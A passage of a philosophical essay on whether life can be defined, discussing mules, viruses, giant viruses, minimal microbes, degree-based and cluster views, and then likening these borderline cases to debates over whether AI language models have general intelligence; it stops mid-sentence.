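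*Evolution, reproduction and definition of life* (Chodasewicz, 2013) discusses several replies. Bernard Korzeniewski calls the mule a defective living thing, like a television that does everything except show a picture. Chodasewicz rejects this because it turns the definition into a rule with exceptions. Tibor Gánti, who developed a theory of the simplest possible living system, separates what every living thing must do at each moment, such as metabolise, from what the living world needs to continue, such as reproduction. A mule then has to meet only the first requirement. Chodasewicz objects that evolution has no goal of keeping the living world going. That is true, but Gánti's distinction seems to need only the fact that life would die out if nothing reproduced.

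Chodasewicz himself replies that only populations evolve, not individuals. Natural selection depends on some members leaving fewer offspring than others, or none. An animal that dies young was still alive, and he thinks the same is true of the mule, because it carries genes from its parents' evolving populations. He therefore defines a living individual as a self-sustaining object that belongs to a set of things capable of Darwinian evolution. The word "self-sustaining" is meant to exclude the droppings and artefacts that a population also produces. *The essence of life* similarly splits NASA's definition into one for a form of life, which evolves, and one for a living entity, which sustains itself.

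This handles the ordinary mule well, but it makes being alive depend on other organisms. If a disease killed every horse and donkey and left one mule, that mule would no longer belong to a population that could evolve, though the mule itself would not have changed. Chodasewicz could say that its ancestry is enough, but then an exact copy of the mule built from raw chemicals would not be alive, even though it functioned in the same way.

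Cleland and Chyba suggest that some early organisms may have metabolised and divided without copying themselves accurately enough for natural selection to work. If astronauts found similar organisms, they would be unlikely to call them lifeless just because a definition of life required natural selection.

Self-copying programs can evolve but aren't chemical. In Tierra, a system that Thomas Ray built in the early 1990s, short programs copy themselves with occasional changes and compete for space in a computer's memory. NASA's definition excludes them only because it contains the word "chemical". The biologist John Maynard Smith's definition would include them, because it counts any population with multiplication, heredity and variation as alive. Chodasewicz points out that anyone who would accept alien life with a different chemistry has to explain why life needs chemistry at all.

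### Lists of properties

Another approach is to collect the features organisms usually share. Farmer and Belin, who worked on artificial life, listed eight. Life is a pattern in space and time. It reproduces, stores information about itself, metabolises and interacts with its surroundings. Its parts depend on each other, it stays stable when disturbed, and it can evolve.

If a thing must have all eight properties to be alive, a mule doesn't qualify, because it can't reproduce. If it needs only most of them, somebody has to say which ones and how many. This problem is called combinatory vagueness, and the word "religion" has it too. Rennard adds that a list doesn't explain why these properties belong on it or why they tend to occur together.

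The table below roughly classifies the five cases under each definition. A defender of any definition might dispute some of the entries.

| Case | Metabolism | Self-production | Darwinian evolution | List of properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mule | Alive | Alive | Alive only as a member of a population | Has most |
| Fire | Alive | Disputable | Not alive | Has a few |
| Salt crystal | Not alive | Not alive | Not alive | Has a few |
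| Dormant seed | Unclear | Unclear | Alive as a member of a population, if it counts as self-sustaining | Has several |
| Self-copying program | Not alive | Not alive | Alive only without the word "chemical" | Has many |

### Is biology waiting for a theory?

Cleland and Chyba think such disputes are unavoidable for now. People can define "bachelor" by examining their own concept, because the category exists only through human conventions. This method doesn't work for water. Before molecular theory, people could only list water's noticeable properties, such as being wet, tasteless and good for quenching thirst, and they could argue endlessly about which were essential. Alchemists even called nitric acid "strong water". Molecular theory ended the argument by showing that water is H₂O, whether liquid, ice or steam, and that nitric acid is something else.

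On this view, metabolism and reproduction are like water's wetness and tastelessness. They help us to recognise life, but we don't know what, if anything, explains these features. Cleland and Chyba accept that life may turn out not to be a natural category, just as jade proved to be two different minerals. If life has no underlying nature, they say, how we define it will remain a matter of linguistic choice.

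The lack of a theory is hard to remedy because biologists have only one example of life to study. All known life has a common origin, so a feature that every organism shares may be essential to life or may have been inherited from the same ancestor. Someone who had met only one family, all of them red-haired, would have similar trouble deciding whether red hair was a human trait. Finding life with an independent origin would help a great deal, but even microbes on Mars might not qualify. Meteorites have carried material between Mars and Earth, so the two planets' organisms could be related (Abbott and Persson, 2026, *The problem of defining life*).

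Chodasewicz replies that biology already has a central theory, evolution, and that a definition can rest on it. Biologists understand organisms far better than alchemists understood water. But evolutionary theory explains what happens in populations whose members reproduce and vary. It doesn't show that everything with a metabolism must belong to such a population. Chodasewicz concedes that the relation between metabolism and evolution is unclear, so he offers only a working definition.

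Basing a definition on the best theory of the day is also risky. In *Why the term ‘life’ is important to research in astrobiology* (2022), Cleland points out that alchemists thought water was an indivisible element. A definition of water based on their theory would have been precise but wrong.

### One word for several concepts

In *Why I stopped worrying about the definition of life*, Machery (2011) suggests that a theory might not be enough to settle the matter. People who try to define life want to define either the everyday concept or a scientific one. He argues that the everyday concept can't be defined and that defining a scientific one is pointless.

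Machery's argument about the everyday concept of life draws on psychology. People classify typical members of a category faster and more reliably than unusual ones, which would be hard to explain if they checked each thing against a definition. Experiments also found no difference in how long people take to process "murder" and "kill", though "murder" should take longer if it meant killing plus some further conditions. A philosopher could still look for a definition that happens to match people's judgements about what is alive, but Machery argues that she would have to ignore many of those judgements. He adds that ignoring different ones would lead to different definitions, with no good way to choose between them.

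Machery argues that scientists in different disciplines need different definitions of life. Researchers on the origin of life need a loose definition that covers systems simpler than any cell. Researchers on artificial life should want a strict one, because nobody would be convinced that a program was alive if it met only a loose definition. Synthetic biologists, who try to build living systems in the laboratory, can watch whether their products evolve, but a space probe can't observe for long enough. Machery asks which definition would tell us what life is if every field settled on its own.

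He also notices that scientists who say they want a scientific definition often reject candidates by appealing to everyday judgements, as in the mule objection. Zoologists accepted a concept of fish that excluded whales, so a biologist could in principle accept a technical concept of life that excluded mules. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on what the concept is for.

Machery makes a good case against a single definition of life, but his argument doesn't show that defining life is pointless. Biologists use several concepts of species. One groups organisms that can produce fertile offspring together, which helps in studying how populations become genetically incompatible but doesn't work for bacteria. Several concepts of life could each be useful for some purposes, just as Carnap allowed several explications of one word.

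### Life as a set of processes

The philosopher John Dupré has a different reason for doubting that life has necessary and sufficient conditions. In *The Meaning of ‘Life’* (2025), he argues that organisms are processes rather than things. A process, unlike a table, has to keep changing to persist. A sleeping dog would be dead if the trillions of chemical events going on inside it all stopped. An organism can also change almost completely and still be the same organism, as a caterpillar does when it becomes a butterfly.

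Processes often have no sharp boundaries, and Dupré thinks this is true of living ones. A lichen, for example, is a partnership between a fungus and algae or bacteria. He thinks whether it is one organism or many depends on why one is asking. Someone studying evolution may want to trace each partner's descent, while someone studying how the lichen feeds will treat it as a whole.

Being a process is at most a necessary condition for life, because inflation and coastal erosion are processes too. Treating it as necessary is also a problem, because all activity can stop in a frozen embryo that later grows into a healthy animal. If life requires continuous change, the embryo wasn't alive while it was frozen.

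The lack of sharp boundaries also supports Dupré's conclusion less than he suggests. Lichens are clearly alive, even when it is unclear where one ends and another begins. His argument from diversity is better. Living things differ so much that a definition covering all of them, and possible aliens, would have to be very abstract, and he thinks it would tell us little. He considers Sara Imari Walker's proposal that a thing is alive if its assembly index, roughly the number of steps needed to put it together from smaller parts, is above 15. A smartphone meets this condition but isn't alive, though finding one on a distant planet would be excellent evidence that something had lived there.

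Dupré also doubts that the answer matters much. He can't see why we would ask whether an alien was alive once we knew whether it was conscious, intelligent and able to suffer.

### Definitions as working tools

In *Is defining life pointless?*, Bich and Green (2016) reply to such pessimism. They agree that there is no consensus on necessary and sufficient conditions, but argue that definitions have other uses in research. Quanta Magazine quotes their view that a definition's value depends on its effect on research, not on consensus. It also reports that other philosophers consider this approach a cop-out.

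Research on the origin of life offers some support for Bich and Green. Machery describes a group of chemists who adopted the Darwinian definition and concluded that they should look for molecules whose numbers grow exponentially, because natural selection seemed to require such growth. The definition gave them a specific kind of molecule to try to make.

A researcher's definition of life can also affect what they leave out. In *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells*, Shirt-Ediss (2016) studies protocells, simple chemical compartments that may have come before true cells. Researchers who think of life as evolution concentrate on molecules that copy themselves and treat the compartment mainly as a container. Those who think of it as self-production ask how the membrane and the reactions inside it came to support each other. Shirt-Ediss takes the second approach and models,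 for example, how water flowing through the membrane could change the chemistry inside. Both groups can learn something without either being wrong about the word "life".

A working definition is also easier to give up. *Q&A* describes NASA's definition as based on a theory about what can exist. Its supporters exclude beings made of pure energy only because they don't believe in them, and would revise the definition at once if explorers met any. This is sensible, but it means the definition can't be used as evidence that life must be chemical.

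Abbott and Persson, a biologist and a philosopher at Lund University, want a definition that is useful across fields. They find NASA's definition too broad, because almost anything is a chemical system, and too narrow, because artificial cells probably won't have evolved. Neither complaint is very convincing, because the definition also requires the system to sustain itself and be able to evolve, but doesn't require it to have evolved already.

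Abbott and Persson instead suggest applying Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance to life. Wittgenstein pointed out that games have no single feature in common but resemble one another in overlapping ways. Similarly, a thing would count as living if it is similar enough overall to other living things, even if it lacks some typical properties.

To try this out, they collected about 30 criteria from textbooks and research papers and scored 32 entities on each, from humans and yeast to snowflakes and clay crystals. A program then grouped the entities by similarity. It put all the undisputed organisms in one large group, along with red blood cells and sperm, and all the undisputed non-living things in the other, along with viruses. The blood cells and sperm met only slightly more criteria (14 or 15) than the viruses (12 or 13).

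Abbott and Persson also tested whether the criteria could predict which entities are alive. When they counted all seven disputed cases as non-living, feeding and homeostasis (keeping internal conditions stable) predicted all 32 cases correctly. When they counted the disputed cases as living, the prediction was right for only 14. They take this as a sign that more information doesn't necessarily help. But calling everything alive would have been right 24 times, so the failure may have more to do with the statistical method than with life.

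The grouping suggests that "living" isn't an arbitrary label, because organisms share many properties that other things lack. But it still depends on judgement, since the researchers chose the entities and criteria, decided whether a bacterium has a purpose, and gave every criterion the same weight. They call their results preliminary and propose to repeat the process with better choices. The trial also included no mules, fires, dormant seeds or self-copying programs, so it leaves open how similar to organisms such things must be to count as living.

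### What biologists have managed without a definition

The lack of a definition has done little harm to most of biology. Without agreeing on what life is, biologists discovered the structure of DNA, worked out much of how cells function, explained how populations evolve and made a bacterium with a drastically reduced genome. A geneticist can study how fruit flies inherit eye colour without defining life. Chodasewicz says that even people who study viruses can do fruitful work without deciding whether viruses are alive.

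The lack of an agreed definition causes problems when researchers can't take for granted what counts as alive. People planning a search for life on another planet have to decide what their instruments should detect. In the laboratory, two teams could each claim to have made the first living system from scratch, one because its molecules evolve and the other because its cells maintain themselves. They could agree on every experimental result and still disagree about who had succeeded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that using one word for different concepts costs researchers time and money.

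Ray titled his 1993 account of Tierra, his system of evolving computer programs, *How I Created Life in a Virtual Universe*. Other researchers can read the programs line by line and watch them evolve, so the dispute over that title isn't due to a lack of facts about Tierra.

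## Are viruses alive, and can something be alive to a degree?

Biologists know in detail how viruses work but disagree about whether viruses are alive. The planetary scientist Charles Lineweaver, quoted by OpenMind, expects biologists to split evenly on the question. Opinions also seem easy to change. When students in an introductory microbiology course debated the question, 79% changed their minds, compared with 25% in a debate about childhood immunisation, according to Koh and Ling (2013) in *On the Liveliness of Artificial Life*.

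### What a virus does in a cell

Outside a cell, a virus is a tiny particle called a virion. It consists of DNA or RNA inside a protein shell, the capsid, and some virions also have a fatty envelope. A virion has no metabolism, so it doesn't take in food or release energy. It also has no working ribosomes, the molecular machines that cells use to build proteins. By itself, it can't grow or copy itself.

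López-García and Moreira (2012), in *Viruses in Biology*, describe what happens when a virion meets a suitable cell. Its DNA or RNA enters the cell, and the capsid either stays outside or breaks down. The cell then makes proteins from the viral genes, using its own machinery and energy. Some of these proteins copy the viral genome, while others form new capsids, which assemble spontaneously around the copies. If the cell makes many virions quickly, it bursts and releases them. Some viral genomes instead join the cell's DNA and remain inactive for generations, until some form of stress starts the production of virions.

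The two sides largely agree about these steps. López-García and Moreira trace the dispute to an older one about how life began. In 1929 the geneticist Hermann Muller proposed that the first organism was a primitive gene, and he saw little difference between genes and viruses. The biochemist Alexander Oparin thought of life as a self-regulating system of chemical reactions, and a virion has no such system.

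### The case against

Moreira and López-García argued in 2009 that viruses are not alive. A definition of life based on metabolism clearly excludes them. One based only on evolution might include them, but it would also include computer viruses that mutate, which few people would call alive. Moreira and López-García also denied that viruses evolve by themselves. Because cells copy viruses, they argued, cells evolve them, just as people evolve technology.

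The last argument is weak. A tapeworm can't evolve without hosts either, but nobody concludes that the tapeworm itself doesn't evolve. Viral genomes vary, pass on their differences and spread at different rates, which is all that Darwinian evolution requires. López-García and Moreira themselves point out that viruses evolve fast enough for geneticists to test theories on them.

They also imagined a lifeless planet with everything that life needs. If someone scattered every known virus on it, the virions would decay. If someone scattered every known bacterium instead, some would probably survive, multiply and spread. This shows how dependent viruses are, but lions would also soon die out if they were the only life on a planet. Many of the scattered bacteria would die too, because they can live only inside other cells.

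Moreira and López-García answered that such bacteria still have some metabolism, and that they descend from free-living ancestors that had more, whereas there is no evidence that viruses ever had any. The first point is a real difference between these bacteria and viruses, but it is hard to see why ancestry should decide whether something is alive now. A published reply, *Reasons to include viruses in the tree of life*, accepts that one might call viruses "molecular parasites" but insists that they are still living entities.

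### Is the infected cell the living virus?

The French biologist Patrick Forterre thinks that people who call viruses lifeless mistakenly judge them by the virion, which is inactive, instead of the infected cell, which is active. In *The Origin, Nature and Definition of Viruses (and Life)*, he calls a cell that a virus has taken over a "virocell" and regards it as a new kind of cellular organism. He compares counting virions to estimate the number of viruses with counting fish eggs to estimate the number of fish.

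Some viruses destroy the chromosome of the bacterium they infect, leaving only the viral genome in the cell. Some bacterial viruses build a compartment like a cell nucleus, with a wall of viral protein, and other viral proteins hold it in the middle of the cell. Many ocean viruses carry genes that alter the cell's metabolism during infection, including genes for photosynthesis. *Viral infection in the ocean* describes the result as a metabolism different from that of the uninfected cell. If the virus is the infected cell, or virocell, then viruses do have a metabolism.

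Moreira and López-García considered a similar proposal, which identified the virus with the structures inside the cell where new virions form. They objected that an organism shouldn't include parts of another organism. By the proposal's reasoning, a tapeworm would include the person it lives in. The comparison with fish eggs is also limited, because a fish egg contains the genes for a whole fish, while a virion lacks the genes for the ribosomes and most of the other machinery in the infected cell.

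The tapeworm comparison works less well for infections in which a bacterium loses its chromosome, because a person with a tapeworm still runs her own body, whereas the bacterium can no longer direct anything. But the virus still hasn't built the machinery it uses, and controlling a cell doesn't make the virus a cell. Forterre could answer that the infected cell is nevertheless a different organism from the original, even if it has the same machinery. Everyone can agree that the infected cell is active. Whether to call it a living virus or a living cell with a virus in it depends on where one draws the boundary of the organism, and the chemistry seems compatible with both descriptions.

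### What lies between viruses and cells

Viruses and cells used to be easy to tell apart by size. In 1992 researchers found a microbe that they took for a bacterium, and biologists didn't recognise it as a virus, now called Mimivirus, until 2003. As Forterre explains in *Giant Viruses and the Tree of Life*, its particles are 750 nanometres long, large enough to see with an ordinary microscope, and a dye for bacterial cell walls stained them. Its genome has about 1.2 million base pairs (the units of DNA length) and contains genes for parts of the protein-making machinery, though it still depends on its host's ribosomes. Pandoraviruses have more than 2,000 genes, while the smallest viruses have two.

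Some bacteria live in much the same way as Mimivirus. *Eukaryogenesis* compares it with *Rickettsia bellii*, a bacterium that can multiply in the same kind of amoeba. The two have genomes of similar size, and both have enzymes for copying DNA and transcribing it into RNA. Yet by the usual standard only the bacterium is alive, even though people speak of a viral "life cycle" and of "live" vaccines. The comparison is a good argument against using size or dependence on a host as the criterion for life. But *Rickettsia* has its own ribosomes for making proteins, which Mimivirus lacks.

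Some infectious agents are much simpler than viruses. A viroid is a loop of RNA, typically 250 to 400 units long, that infects plants. It has no capsid and no genes for proteins, so the plant's enzymes copy it. A prion is a misfolded protein and has no genes. It makes normal copies of the same protein misfold, and it can cause fatal brain disease.

In 2025 researchers reported a microbe, *Sukunaarchaeum mirabile*, that has the protein-making machinery of a cell but hardly any metabolism, which is almost the opposite problem from Mimivirus. It belongs to the archaea, single-celled organisms that resemble bacteria but have a separate evolutionary history. The researchers were studying bacteria that live with a species of plankton when they found a small ring of unfamiliar DNA, as UA.News recounts in *Archaea With a 238,000-Base-Pair Genome Found Near Japan*. The ring has 238,000 base pairs,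 about a fifth as many as Mimivirus, and is the smallest genome known for an archaeon, though not for a cell. *Morphology, ultrastructure, genomics, and phylogeny of Euplotes vanleeuwenhoeki sp. nov* gives the smallest bacterial genome known in 2020 as 112,031 base pairs.

More than half of the *Sukunaarchaeum* genome is for copying DNA and making proteins, according to Quanta Magazine's *A Cell So Minimal That It Challenges Definitions of Life* (2025). Other cells with tiny genomes can still do some chemistry of their own, such as making amino acids or vitamins or getting energy from sugars. *Sukunaarchaeum* appears to have lost all of this. So Moreira and López-García's first answer about dependent bacteria, that they keep some metabolism, doesn't seem to work for this microbe.

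The insect symbiont *Sulcia* has kept a large part of its metabolism but very little of the machinery for copying DNA, whereas *Sukunaarchaeum* has kept much of its copying machinery but almost no metabolism. *Stable nutritional endosymbiosis across cryptic diversity of a leafhopper species complex* reports 193 protein-coding genes in the *Sulcia* of the leafhoppers it examines, almost the same number as the 189 in *Sukunaarchaeum*. *Sulcia* uses 43 of its genes to make eight of the ten amino acids that its host needs from food or symbionts, but it has only three for copying and repairing DNA.

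| Entity | Genetic material | What it can do | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prion | None | Make other proteins misfold | Genes, metabolism, ribosomes |
| Viroid | About 250–400 units of RNA | Get a plant cell to copy it | Genes for proteins, metabolism, ribosomes |
| Smallest viruses | Two genes | Supply a copying protein and a capsid | Metabolism, ribosomes |
| Mimivirus | About 1.2 million base pairs | Supply its own copying enzymes and parts of the protein-making machinery | Ribosomes, an independent energy supply |
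| *Sukunaarchaeum* | 238,000 base pairs | Copy its DNA and make proteins | Almost all known metabolic pathways |
| *Sulcia* | 193 protein-coding genes | Make amino acids and proteins | Most genes for copying and repairing DNA |

Biologists know *Sukunaarchaeum* only from its genome. Nobody has seen the microbe or identified its host, as UA.News notes in *Scientists describe archaeon with 189 protein-coding genes*. About a quarter of the genome encodes large membrane proteins whose function is unknown. Similar proteins in other archaea suggest that the microbe is a parasite. According to Focus, in *Розширює межі поняття "бути живим"*, its discoverers first said that it probably lived like a virus but later dropped the claim to avoid confusion about how to classify it.

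Focus also reports that the molecular biologist Thorsten Allers considers autonomous reproduction the key criterion for life. *Sukunaarchaeum* seems to meet this criterion because it has its own machinery for copying DNA and making proteins. But it has to get the raw materials from other organisms, and "autonomous" could mean either copying itself with its own machinery or reproducing without help from other organisms.

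Forterre uses such cases to argue that no sharp line separates the living from the non-living. A plasmid is a piece of DNA that cells copy alongside their own chromosomes. The smallest plasmid has a single gene, for a copying protein, and the smallest virus has a gene of that kind plus one for a capsid. If the virus is alive and the plasmid is not, one extra gene makes the difference. He makes a similar point about mitochondria, the parts of our cells that release energy from food. They descend from free-living bacteria that gradually lost their independence. Most biologists would call those bacteria alive but not the mitochondria, though nobody can say at which step life ended.

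The mitochondria example is the more convincing of the two. One gene can make a big difference, so the small gap between a plasmid and a virus doesn't prove that they are nearly alike. But even a gradual change doesn't show that the two ends are the same, any more than dusk shows that day and night are. Since there is no clear line, Forterre counts as living any separate biological object that plays a part in the process of life, which can include a single protein. This avoids drawing a line between bacteria and mitochondria, but few people would call a protein alive.

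### Life as a matter of degree

Another response is that some things are more alive than others. In 2010 Bruylants and colleagues proposed using fuzzy sets. A thing either belongs to an ordinary set or doesn't, but it can belong to a fuzzy set to any degree from 0 to 1. A stone might belong to the set of living things to degree 0, a bacterium to degree 1 and a virus to degree 0.5. The 0.5 is the degree to which the virus is alive, not the probability that it is, so someone could know everything about the virus and still give it 0.5.

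Malaterre and Chartier (2019) also think life comes in degrees, but they looked at several properties instead of one overall number. They used a computer to search about 30,000 scientific articles for the properties that biologists discuss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists their eight groups of properties, which include metabolism, cell structure, genetics, the ability to evolve, and three kinds of interaction with the environment. This method is less arbitrary than one philosopher's list, but how often scientists write about a property doesn't measure how much of it a thing has. For example, one of the groups includes immune responses in humans, which probably reflects the amount of medical research on viruses and bacteria more than the nature of life.

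The table below gives a small example of combining several properties into a single score. A score of 1 means that a thing clearly has the property, 0.5 that it has it partly or only with help, and 0 that it lacks it. The scores are rough, and those for the virus apply to one whose normal form is the virion. The last three columns give the totals with equal weights, with 70% of the weight on metabolism, and with 70% on evolution. In the last two, each other property gets 10%.

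| | Metabolism | Own boundary | Copying | Evolution | Equal weights | Mostly metabolism | Mostly evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Virus | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Prion | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Flame | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

The bacterium always comes first. With equal weights, the virus is second and the flame third. If metabolism matters most, the flame ranks above the virus, and if evolution matters most, the flame drops below the prion. Among these three, only the order of the virus and the prion is fixed, because the virus scores at least as high as the prion on every property. The flame ranks above the virus only if metabolism has more weight than evolution plus half the weight of having a boundary. Someone who thinks a flame is obviously less alive than a virus can use this to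 rule out some weights, but the choice of weights then rests on that judgement and doesn't support it.

The totals also depend on how the scores are combined and what is being scored. Fuzzy logic often combines several conditions by taking the lowest score, on the principle that a thing has to meet all of them. The virus, the prion and the flame then all get 0, so they no longer differ in degree. If the virus is taken to be Forterre's virocell, it gets 1 for metabolism and 1 for having a boundary, and its total with equal weights rises from 0.5 to 0.875.

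The total is also misleading for mules. If a mule gets 1 for metabolism and for its boundary but 0 for copying and evolution, its total is 0.5, the same as the virus's, even though a mule is clearly alive and a virus is a disputed case. The four separate scores are more useful because they show that the mule and the virus lack different things. They leave open how alive each one is overall, but biologists may not need to answer that question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most researchers regard the difference between living and non-living things as one of kind, not degree.

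### What might hold the properties together

Abbott and Persson's grouping of organisms by overall similarity doesn't explain why the typical properties of life occur together. The property-cluster view tries to explain this. The philosopher Richard Boyd developed it for natural categories in general, and Antonio Diéguez and others have applied it to life. On this view, a category such as life is a set of properties that tend to occur together because something keeps them together. No single property is necessary, so a mule can be alive without reproducing.

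In a cell, the properties of life seem to support each other. Metabolism supplies the energy and materials for copying DNA, DNA contains the instructions for the enzymes that run the metabolism, and the membrane keeps them together. Natural selection removes most cells in which one of these parts fails. A flame uses fuel and spreads, but it has nothing like this arrangement. It doesn't carry instructions for making a better flame, so there is no reason to expect it to have the other properties of life.

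If this explanation is right, things should have some of these properties without the others mainly where something else supplies what is missing. The cases above fit this well. Viruses can do without metabolism because cells provide it, and *Sukunaarchaeum* probably gets its nutrients from a host. *Sulcia* lives inside an insect that depends on it for food and has evolved to support it. The explanation also suggests that something like a virus couldn't last on a planet without cells, which is what Moreira and López-García's thought experiment assumes.

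The properties in the cluster could also occur together because all known cells share ancestors. Cells may all use DNA only because they inherited it, although some way of storing instructions might be essential to anything that does what cells do. Biologists can test parts of this by removing genes from cells or building simple cells in the laboratory.

The cluster view explains why "alive" is a useful word even without a strict definition. It also identifies the similarities that matter, which are those that help keep the others in place. But it doesn't specify how many properties are enough, so the combinatory vagueness remains. A virus has some of the properties in the cluster and gets the rest from a cell, so one can describe it either as an unusual living thing or as a lifeless thing that depends on living ones. López-García and Moreira report that the committee that names viruses similarly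 defines a virus species by overlapping combinations of features, with no single feature required of every member.

### What more facts could settle

Some open questions about these cases are factual. If researchers find the host of *Sukunaarchaeum*, they can learn what it takes from the host and how it gets energy. Its membrane proteins may do some unrecognised chemistry, which would mean it has more of a metabolism than it seems to. Finding a virus with genes for a complete ribosome would undermine Forterre's division of the living world into things that encode ribosomes and things that encode capsids.

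The origin of viruses is also a factual question. A study of protein shapes, which the Microbiology Society (2016) describes, concluded that viruses most likely came from early cells that contained RNA. Forterre thinks the first viruses arose when parasitic RNA in early cells acquired capsid proteins. He also thinks most viral genes originated in viruses, whereas Moreira and López-García stress how many genes viruses have taken from cells. Better genome comparisons could bring the two sides closer together on these points. But showing that viruses descend from cells wouldn't settle whether they stopped being alive when they gave up metabolism or became a different kind of living thing, a question the Microbiology Society raises.

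Questions of this other kind include whether metabolism is necessary for life and whether an infected cell is one organism or two. Two biologists could agree about every molecular step of an infection and still answer them differently. A new theory of life might give them a reason to prefer one answer, as molecular theory did for water, but another fact about viruses probably wouldn't. Doctors can manage without an answer. They need to know that an antibiotic that blocks bacterial ribosomes won't stop a virus, which is true whether or not the virus is alive.

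Whether viruses are alive is a separate question from whether they belong on the tree of life, the diagram of how all organisms are related. No gene occurs in every virus, and both Forterre and his opponents think viruses arose several times. This is a good reason not to give viruses a single branch, but it isn't evidence that they are lifeless. If life had begun separately on Earth and another planet, the two kinds wouldn't fit on one tree either, yet both would be alive.

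## Which systems are borderline cases of general intelligence?

Researchers can examine language models in detail and still disagree about whether they have general intelligence, much as biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive. The researchers may differ over how much ability is enough, which abilities matter, or what "general intelligence" means. These disagreements are easier to tell apart in simpler cases.

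### Calculators, chess engines and animals

A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic but can't do anything else, so nobody regards it as a borderline case of general intelligence. The same is true of a chess engine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that the best chess program couldn't find its way to city hall, and a self-driving car couldn't make a valid chess move if someone held a chessboard in front of its camera.

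The more things a system can do, the harder it can be to say whether it is general. Suppose an engineer puts programs for chess, driving and translation in one box, with a switch that sends each problem to the right program. Three programs don't make the box general. If she added programs until it held ten thousand, covering most of what people do at work and at home, some people would call it general and others wouldn't. They would disagree partly about how many kinds of task are enough. They would also disagree about which abilities matter, because anyone who expects a general system to learn new tasks would reject the box however many programs it held.

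Apes are a borderline case mostly because "general intelligence" can mean different things, so two people could agree on every fact about apes and still disagree about whether they have it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, and they ask why apes aren't the standard for machines. An ape can find food, use tools and deal with rivals, so it is far more general than a chess engine. Apes have a fair amount of general intelligence if the term means breadth, but no ape has it if the term means the abilities of a human adult.

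Octopuses are harder to classify, partly because we understand them less well. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that octopuses evolved in a very different environment and that we struggle even to understand their goals. A test designed for apes could easily miss what an octopus does well, so an octopus may look like a borderline case only because the available tests are poor. Better tests would help, but we would still have to decide how much weight to give an ability such as controlling eight arms independently.

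### An argument against a single scale

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel use such cases to argue against what they call the linear model of intelligence. This model places all systems on one scale, from narrow AI through human-level general intelligence to superintelligence, which exceeds human ability in practically every field. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Intelligence is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments.

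By this definition, general intelligence is a matter of degree. Even a very simple system that uses information can achieve some goals in some environments, and no finite system, not even a human, can achieve every goal in every environment.

How well a system achieves goals can also vary across very many types of goals and environments. A model that gives a single score would have to sort goals and environments into types, weight each type and combine the results. It could even lower the total for a serious weakness, however strong the system is elsewhere. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine that such a model, Model X, gives a system a score of 3.56. They argue that there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

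Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex visual processing, but it is unclear whether this ability belongs in the same category as solving word puzzles. Leaving vision out of a measure of intelligence omits a large part of human thinking, but including it requires a weight, and nothing in the concept of intelligence determines what that weight should be.

Using humans as the standard doesn't solve this. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say the standard shifts, because people stopped treating chess as a pinnacle of intellect once machines mastered it. The standard also provides no way to weigh a machine's strengths against its weaknesses, and it favours whatever humans are good at.

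They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman feats with errors that few people would make. A "familiar intelligence" resembles ours, either in behaviour or in how it works. Their main example of strangeness is the image classifier, a program that labels pictures. A change too slight for people to see can make it mislabel a picture. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that such programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people don't notice. This challenges some critics' conclusion that the programs hadn't learned the concepts at all.

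Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these errors to optical illusions, which nobody takes as evidence that people lack general intelligence. They conclude that neither a bizarre failure at one kind of task nor a high IQ score settles whether a system has general intelligence. That seems right about single results. But a system that fails at many everyday tasks achieves a narrower range of goals, so it is less general by their own definition, whether its errors are strange or familiar.

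### Which comparisons survive?

Even if no set of weights is correct, almost all of them give the same result for some comparisons. Suppose there are ten kinds of task, one of which is arithmetic. A calculator scores 1 at arithmetic and 0 at everything else, while a person scores 0.2 at arithmetic and 0.6 at everything else. With equal weights, the person averages 0.56 and the calculator 0.1. The calculator scores higher only if arithmetic gets more than about 43% of the total weight, and hardly anyone would defend that weighting as a measure of general intelligence.

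Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. Their argument rules out a complete ranking of all systems but still allows many individual comparisons.

The comparison between people and language models is much less secure, because it depends on how tasks are weighted. Suppose a model scores 0.9 on tasks that one can do through text and 0.3 on all others, while a person scores 0.6 on both. The model scores higher overall only if text tasks get more than half of the weight. An office manager and a plumber could reasonably disagree about whether they should, since the office manager does much more work through text.

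Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that a single number loses a lot of information if abilities correlate only weakly. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who thought human abilities were largely separate. This part of their case is weaker, because test scores correlate among people and among AI models. But those correlations are little help in comparing a person with a model.

People can still use "general intelligence" as a yes-or-no label even if it comes in degrees. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves write of achieving a "broad enough" range of goals. But general intelligence has so many dimensions that the main difficulty is deciding which goals the range has to include, so the vagueness is more combinatory than a matter of degree.

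### The claim that language models already qualify

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues in San Diego take the opposite approach and start from clear cases. In their *Nature* comment article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin et al., 2026), they answer that it does.

Chen and colleagues informally define a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They don't try to turn this into a strict test. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, which summarises the article for philosophers, they think any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but that we can recognise clear cases without one, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and calculators, which don't. We infer other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and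 colleagues want to judge machines in the same way.

They also list things general intelligence doesn't require. Johnson, who wrote the university's announcement of the article, names four: perfection, mastery of every subject, a human way of thinking, and abilities beyond those of any person. Individual humans have only the third, so it would be unfair to demand the others of a machine.

Chen and colleagues then sort the evidence into three tiers:

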